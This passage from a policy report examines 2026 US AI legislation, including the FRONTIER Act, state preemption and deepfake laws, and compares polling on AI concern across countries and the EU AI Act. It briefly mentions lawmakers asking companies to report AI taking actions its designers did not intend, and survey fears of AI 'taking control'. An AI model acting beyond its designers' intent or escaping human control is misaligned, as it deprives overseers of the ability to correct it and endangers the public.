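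On July 23, the sponsors introduced the part on powerful models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. The bill would override state rules only on those three subjects, but they cover the main provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still protect minors and enforce their general laws.

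This version won over many of the critics. *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, collects praise from AI safety groups and from the pro-industry Alliance for a Better Future. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere, but thought passing it "still seems like a pretty heavy lift". Support from both camps may mean that the bill is well designed, but it may also mean that companies would accept one national set of audits to be rid of the state laws. Some supporters wanted the state laws to stay in force until the federal rules were ready. The bill as introduced has no clause tying preemption to the new federal duties, so the limits on states might remain even if a court struck down those duties.

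The sponsors gave reasons other than public opinion. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte said the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk, give developers clear rules and keep the United States ahead. One endorser cited the Hugging Face break-in, and another said the sponsors had been watching the same news as everyone else. The bill appears to be mainly the work of specialists responding to other specialists.

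By September, lawmakers of both parties seemed more willing to regulate AI, though McDaniel (2026) warned in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that regulation might take time. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. The draft did not become law that autumn. The House had sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's database entry, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed it as pending there.

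On December 1, Trahan wrote that she was updating the bill. Her new version would place independent evaluators inside the largest laboratories, make developers report near misses, and let the government pause a model if its developer failed to reduce a catastrophic risk. Bills expire when a Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless both chambers pass it within weeks.

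Trahan now cited the exit polls and the local votes on data centers. She wrote that the original requirements had "once felt like the best we could hope for" under Republican control. The election seems to have made at least one important legislator more ambitious, even if few people had based their votes on AI.

### Rules on deepfakes, children and jobs

Congress was much quicker to act on sexual deepfakes. The Take It Down Act passed the House 409 to 2 in 2025, and Trump signed it. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. A bill to let victims of sexual deepfakes sue passed the Senate in January 2026, according to Steptoe (2026), a law firm that tracks federal AI bills. A ban on deceptive AI videos of election candidates had been introduced but had not advanced by August.

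| Subject | What passed | What stalled or failed |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Take It Down Act, 2025 | Right to sue, passed by the Senate only |
| Election deepfakes | Laws in some states, including California | Federal ban |
| Children | California safety rules for companion chatbots, 2025 | A stricter California bill, vetoed in 2025 |
| Jobs | No major federal law | California bill requiring human review of firing decisions, vetoed in 2025 |
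| Catastrophic risk | SB 53, RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024; FRONTIER Act, in committee |

These differences are better explained by whom a law would burden than by how concerned the public is. In YouGov's 2026 survey, 81 percent of Americans were concerned about deepfakes and 76 percent about lost jobs, yet Congress passed a law on deepfakes and nothing comparable on jobs. Hardly anyone will publicly defend people who post fake sexual images of their classmates, and punishing them puts very little burden on AI laboratories. Rules on automation, by contrast, would affect almost every large employer.

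Newsom also preferred milder bills across several subjects. In 2025, he signed a bill that requires companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, to have safeguards for children, but vetoed another that would have kept many such chatbots away from minors altogether. He was clearly willing to regulate AI, having signed 17 AI bills in the month leading up to his 2024 veto of SB 1047.

States acted far more often than Congress. In the first half of 2025, 38 states together adopted more than 100 AI laws, according to the technology site Built In. Very few of these laws concerned catastrophe, so counting AI laws greatly overestimates the response to catastrophic risk.

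Electricity costs also got attention, including from Republicans. In July 2026 the Republican-controlled House Energy and Commerce Committee scheduled votes on 29 bills, including a Ratepayer Protection Act and a bill to protect families from the effects of AI data centers, according to its *Chairman Guthrie Announces Full Committee Markup of 29 Bills* (2026). In June, Democrats had introduced several AI bills under pressure from voters worried about the effects on their communities, according to PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026). Legislators seem to have heard most from voters about nearby data centers.

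The popularity of child protection could become a problem for people who care about catastrophic risk. Wavering Republicans asked for a child safety exemption in the defense bill, and the FRONTIER Act includes one too. If a future Congress won votes for preemption by exempting only children's safety, it could remove the state laws on catastrophic risk while keeping the ones most voters would miss.

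### Lobbying, majorities and China

Three explanations could account for what lawmakers did. Lobbyists may have won because few voters were watching, public majorities may have had enough influence to stop unpopular measures, or officials may have been responding to experts and to competition with China.

| Decision | Majority opinion | Reason officials gave | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal of Biden's order, 2025 | Against: the government was doing too little | The order hindered innovation | Order revoked |
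| SB 1047, 2024 | Depended on the question | The bill targeted size instead of risk | Vetoed |
| Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Against | Protection of children, artists and states' powers | Removed, 99–1 |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Probably in favor: most wanted independent safety standards | Catastrophic risk and one national standard | In committee |

The lobbying explanation fits the details of the laws best. Audits and shutdown requirements disappeared late in the process, when companies were paying close attention and most voters were not. The explanation fits the 99–1 vote against the ban poorly, because much of the industry wanted the ban. Leading the Future's backers launched it the next month, which suggests they no longer thought lobbying was enough.

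The second explanation accounts for that defeat, and the design of American government makes it more plausible. A federal bill usually has to get through a committee, the House, the Senate and the president. If popular support gives one side an independent 60 percent chance of winning at each of these four stages, its chance of passing a law is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13 percent. The same side has about a 97 percent chance of stopping a bill it dislikes, because it needs to win at only one stage. Even with an 80 percent chance at each stage, it would pass its own bill only about 41 percent of the time.

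In practice, the stages are not independent, since a bill that passes the House easily has a better chance in the Senate. But the example shows how the same public could help block preemption and still fail to get a federal law. The absence of a law is therefore weak evidence that Congress ignored the public. Executive orders avoid most of these stages, which may be why the two clearest defeats for majority opinion, the repeal of Biden's order and Trump's action against state laws, both came by executive order.

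Experts' views and rivalry with China best explain when officials acted and what they said. Biden's order followed warnings from scientists and companies, the White House reconsidered its position after Mythos, and the FRONTIER Act changed after specialists criticized the draft. Concern about competition with China worked against regulation. It was the dominant concern about AI in Congress by mid-2025, according to *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation. Some Democrats shared the concern. An article on the website of Rep. Liccardo, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, argued that slowing innovation would let China write the rules for the next century.

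No single explanation covers every case, but the explanations are compatible. Experts and new models put catastrophic risk on the agenda, China gave opponents their best argument, and companies weakened the bills that got furthest. Public opinion mattered most as a limit on how far the industry and the White House could go, which was less influence than strategists who counted on public alarm had hoped for. Comparing how legislators in safe and competitive seats voted on these bills would be a better test than this short list of decisions, several of which involved the same governor or president.

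### Forecasts for the Congress of 2027

Democrats, who will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, argued in the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) that the growth of AI demands action. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, describes plans for bills on electricity costs, independent testing of advanced models and companies' liability for harm. According to the report, any of these bills would face steep odds while Trump is president, because he has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules.

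Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. After their gains in November, Democrats would still need about a dozen Republican senators and dozens of House Republicans. Only a handful of Republicans sponsored the FRONTIER Act, although most Republican voters also thought the government regulated AI too little.

Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, was more optimistic. "The probability of legislation is much higher than people anticipate," he said. He thought a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition, and that Democrats could attach AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass every year. Republicans tried to pass preemption this way in 2025 and failed, but preemption was unpopular, whereas the Democrats would be attaching a popular measure. Trump would then have to decide whether to veto a defense budget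 over it.

Bills on electricity costs may be the easiest to pass. Chuck Schumer, the expected Senate majority leader, listed those costs among his priorities for 2027, and Republicans had already held a committee vote on similar bills. Lofgren, who had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, was seeking to lead the House Science Committee, one of the two committees that received the FRONTIER Act. She promised "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation", which could describe either a strict bill or a mild one.

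Hearings are the most likely next step because they do not need Trump's signature. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wanted AI executives to testify under oath. In October, Lofgren and other senior House Democrats had already asked five companies to report cases in which their AI took actions its designers did not intend. With a majority, they will be able to issue subpoenas. Evidence of such cases could draw more voters' attention to catastrophic risk, which no poll had yet shown to be a priority for more than a few percent of them.

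Analysts disagreed about how far the new Congress would go. In *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, Revell (2026) expected more scrutiny of data centers but noted that analysts still expected AI investment to stay strong. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) predicted that states would keep their differing laws but thought a federal standard was possible. In either case, Barnett's forecast of federal rules on deceptive AI could still come true, because it runs to 2035.

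Before the midterms, Leicht predicted in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that there would be a brief opportunity for a bipartisan law just after them, followed by political chaos once the presidential primaries began. Candidates for 2028 will want positions on AI that set them apart, and a senator running for president has less reason to share credit for a compromise. If Leicht is right, a law on catastrophic risk will probably have to pass in 2027 or wait for the next president.

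## Concern and priority in other countries

Worry about AI is unusually common in the United States, but American voters are not the only ones who give it low priority. In Britain, 1 percent of adults named AI or technology as the country's most important issue in August 2026. The European Union passed a broad AI law even though people in most of the member countries Pew surveyed were less worried than Americans.

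### Concern in 25 countries

Pew asked 28,333 adults in 24 countries its question about excitement and concern over AI between January and April 2025, and asked 5,023 Americans that June (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, *How People Around the World View AI*, 2025). Across countries, a median of 34 percent were more concerned than excited, 42 percent were equally concerned and excited, and 16 percent were more excited. The table shows eight of the 25 countries. Its last two columns are calculated from Pew's figures.

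| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer | More concerned, among those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 2% | 51% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 1% | 51% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% | 2% | 40% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 1% | 29% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 1% | 28% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% | 26% |
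| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% | 16% |

Americans were at the top of the range for concern, but Australians (49 percent), Brazilians (48 percent) and Greeks (47 percent) were so close that the order could be due to chance. More people were mainly concerned than mainly excited in 23 of the 25 countries, all but Israel and South Korea.

Some of the variation between countries comes from people who had no opinion. A quarter of Indians did not answer, and only 14 percent had heard a lot about AI. Among Indians who answered, 26 percent were mainly concerned. In South Korea nearly everyone answered, but 61 percent chose the middle option. Survey researchers have often found that people in East Asia choose middle answers more readily than Americans do, so the 16 percent figure may understate how concerned South Koreans are about AI.

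Pew's survey methods also differed by country. It interviewed people by phone in 13 countries and in person in ten, and used mainly online panels in Australia and the United States, which both ranked in the top three for concern. People may admit to more worry in an online survey than to an interviewer, but this cannot be the whole explanation, since Pew found just as much concern in Italy, where it interviewed people by phone.

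Awareness of AI was only weakly linked to concern about it. Across all 25 countries the correlation is about 0.36, so awareness accounts for roughly 13 percent of the variation in concern. Japan had the largest share of people who had heard a lot about AI (53 percent), yet concern there was below the median. In Brazil only 22 percent had heard a lot, but 48 percent were mainly concerned.

Opinion has also become more favorable in many places. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses the Ipsos AI Monitor, a survey of 30 countries, to show that the share of people who thought the benefits of AI products outweighed the drawbacks rose in many of them between 2022 and 2025. ChatGPT and the first open letters appeared in this period, so strategists who expected gradual progress to cause alarm would have predicted the opposite. However, the AI Monitor relies on online panels, which in poorer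 countries miss many people with little internet access. Pew found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely to be excited about AI, so the panels may overstate enthusiasm in those countries.

A country's position can depend heavily on the question. Italians matched Americans in Pew's survey, but Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* lists Italy among five countries where 41 to 45 percent gave neutral or "don't know" answers about AI's merits. In the nine-country survey the article draws on, 50 percent of Americans and 46 percent of Britons said AI was already harming society, compared with 35 percent in continental Europe. Left-wing hostility to AI was also mainly American and British, so a gap like the one that has opened between Democrats and Republicans may not appear elsewhere.

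GovAI's review of opinion research, *What does the public think about AI*, notes that AI is a varied and shifting concept, a difficulty that translation makes worse. Even with a perfect translation, a Japanese respondent may think of factory robots and an American of chatbots.

### A concern for the next five years

One international poll seems to contradict the idea that people give AI a low priority. Public First, a British research firm unconnected with the American political network of the same name, surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, which put it ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries.

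People could name more than one top concern, which raises the share for every issue, but asking about the next five years probably affected AI's ranking too. Someone who cannot pay the rent may expect AI to be a bigger problem than rent by 2031 and still vote on rent this year. The result is therefore better evidence of what people expect than of how they would vote in 2026. If the third of people who named AI are right, it will also rise in rankings of current concerns.

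Many of those surveyed described scenarios in which AI "takes control", and loss of human control was among the most common fears, along with lost jobs and misuse. This shows that people outside the United States also think about catastrophic risk. Americans and Canadians were the most negative about AI's effect on society, followed by the French, British and Germans. Nigerians were the most positive, followed by the Vietnamese, Indians and Brazilians. Brazil was among the most hopeful countries in Public First's survey, though it was among the most worried in Pew's. People who expect rapid change may feel uneasy about it and still think it will leave them better off.

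*On the Razor's Edge* (2025), by the campaign group Seismic Foundation, drew on a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe that compared AI with other issues they cared about. The foundation identified five groups closest to taking civic action and announced that the public was "ready to mobilize". Four months later, two of its staff helped write the less hopeful paper by Trippenbach and colleagues on extinction warnings.

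Both could be right if people will act on threats to their families and jobs but not on warnings of extinction. Still, people who say they are ready to act may not do so. Most of the Americans, Germans and Italians who told Battiston and colleagues they would sign a petition never did.

### What Britons name without a list

Ipsos regularly asks British adults to name the most important issue facing the country, then other important issues, without suggesting answers. Its *Issues Index August 2026* (2026) covers 995 adults interviewed between August 5 and 11. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) lets people choose as many issues as they like from a list. It surveyed 3,520 people in October, and the ten issues in its bulletin do not include AI (ONS, 2026).

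| Issue | Most important, no list (Ipsos) | Any mention, no list (Ipsos) | Chosen from a list (ONS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 24% | 42% | 59% |
| The economy | 16% | 32% | 71% |
| Prices or cost of living | 11% | 21% | 90% |
| Health service | 5% | 20% | 79% |
| Crime | 2% | 11% | 56% |
| Unemployment or employment | 2% | 11% | 51% |
| AI or technology | 1% | 3% | – |

Twenty-six people mentioned AI or technology, and five of them put it first. Allowing for chance, the true share who would mention it is probably between 1.5 and 3.5 percent. This is close to the 2 percent of Americans who named technology or AI to Pew a month earlier, although Pew allowed only one answer. Ipsos interviewed people within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, which evidently had not made AI a leading issue in Britain.

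As in the United States, more people would probably have chosen AI from a list. Crime's share was about five times as high on the ONS list as in open-ended answers, while immigration's was only 1.4 times as high, presumably because most people who care about immigration think of it without prompting. If AI's share rose as much as crime's, it would go from 3 percent to about 15, still well behind the health service.

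Five percent of people in professional and managerial households mentioned AI, significantly more than in the country as a whole, while none of the 117 people in skilled manual households did. Those who mentioned it were not the people Bostrom imagined marching over lost jobs. The numbers are tiny, but they fit a technology that so far threatens office work more than skilled manual work. Few supporters of any large party mentioned AI, and the share varied little, from 2 percent of Conservatives to 4 percent of Greens.

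Polls may record some worry about AI as worry about employment. The share of Britons who chose employment as an important issue rose from 31 percent in June 2024 to 54 percent in June 2026, according to an earlier ONS (2026) bulletin. Ordinary unemployment could explain the whole rise, since people did not say what they thought was threatening jobs. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) asked about AI directly in April. Its summary, *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest*, describes widespread fear for jobs and society in every group, but somewhat less fear among people for their own jobs. Americans also fear less for their own jobs than for jobs and society in general.

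One in five Britons expected AI to cause unrest, but only about one in 40 named it among the issues facing the country. When asked about such issues, people seem to name problems they already have. In the Ipsos figures, only 1 percent mentioned nuclear weapons or nuclear war, and nobody mentioned pandemics, six years after Covid. Yet nuclear weapons were among the most common answers when British adults named likely causes of human extinction. British governments plan for nuclear attack and pandemics anyway, because officials and experts do not wait for voters to bring them up.

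The campaign group ControlAI lobbied members of parliament directly, and by December 2025 more than 100 members of the House of Commons and House of Lords had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. That was about 7 percent of the two houses, compared with the 3 percent of the public who mentioned AI to Ipsos. This shows that campaigners can recruit politicians on catastrophic risk while few voters are thinking about it, although backing a campaign commits a member to little more than signing an open letter does.

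Such politicians would not be going against public opinion. In the seven-country experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg, general support for regulating AI was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States. In *The UK AI Compass*, Stone (2026) objects that polls usually measure only whether people are excited or afraid, or for AI or against it. Stone uses a survey of 2,911 UK adults and five focus groups to find out what they want from regulation, which is more useful to a member of parliament deciding on a bill.

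### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The act bans a few uses of AI and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. Most of the large party groups supported the law, so voters had little choice between them on it in the European election that June.

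AI regulation therefore does not require voters to treat the issue as a priority, at least in the EU. Only the Commission can normally propose EU laws, and voters do not elect its members. The Commission already had long experience of regulating products and personal data, and many of the companies that the act would burden most were American. Research reviewed by Cremaschi and colleagues suggests that public knowledge of the law was also limited. China is an even clearer case, because it has had rules on generative AI since 2023 and holds no competitive national elections.

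Differences in public concern do not explain which governments acted. In Pew's survey, a median of 35 percent of people across nine EU countries were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 50 percent in the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg report that support for regulation was somewhat lower in Germany than in Britain or the United States, yet Germany is covered by the EU's AI Act and the United States has no equivalent federal law.

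Perhaps Europeans were less concerned because the EU had passed the AI Act. Pew's figures on trust partly fit this explanation. Among the EU countries, Germans and the Dutch trusted the EU most to regulate AI, and relatively few of them were mainly concerned. Italians and Greeks were among the least trusting and the most concerned. But the EU had only just begun to apply the act when Pew interviewed people, and Poushter and colleagues found that trust in a regulator closely follows people's general opinion of it. Dissatisfaction with government could make people both distrust the EU and worry about AI.

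A law can match what people want even if they did not demand it. Lundgren and Tallberg judged the EU's approach, which emphasizes safety, public authority and international cooperation, closest to the preferences they found across seven countries. They judged the American approach furthest from those preferences, even among Americans. Germany was the only EU member in their sample, so this is weak evidence about Europeans in general. They also recruited respondents from commercial panels, using quotas for age, gender and education, but these quotas cannot ensure that panel members in India or South Africa think like other people there.

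The EU is a less encouraging example for people who worry about catastrophe. The Commission's 2021 draft regulated particular uses of AI and barely covered powerful general-purpose models. Officials and legislators developed most of the rules on those models after ChatGPT caught their attention. The final act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules of this kind in November 2023, when France and Germany each had a young AI company that they hoped would compete with American companies. As in the United States, politicians resisted when a rule would burden an industry they wanted to protect.

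Salience may matter more for keeping a law than for passing one. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing many of the AI Act's high-risk rules after companies complained about the burden and the timetable. Few voters were likely to notice the delay, so the Commission had little reason to fear the kind of public opposition a government can expect from pensioners when it delays a pension increase.
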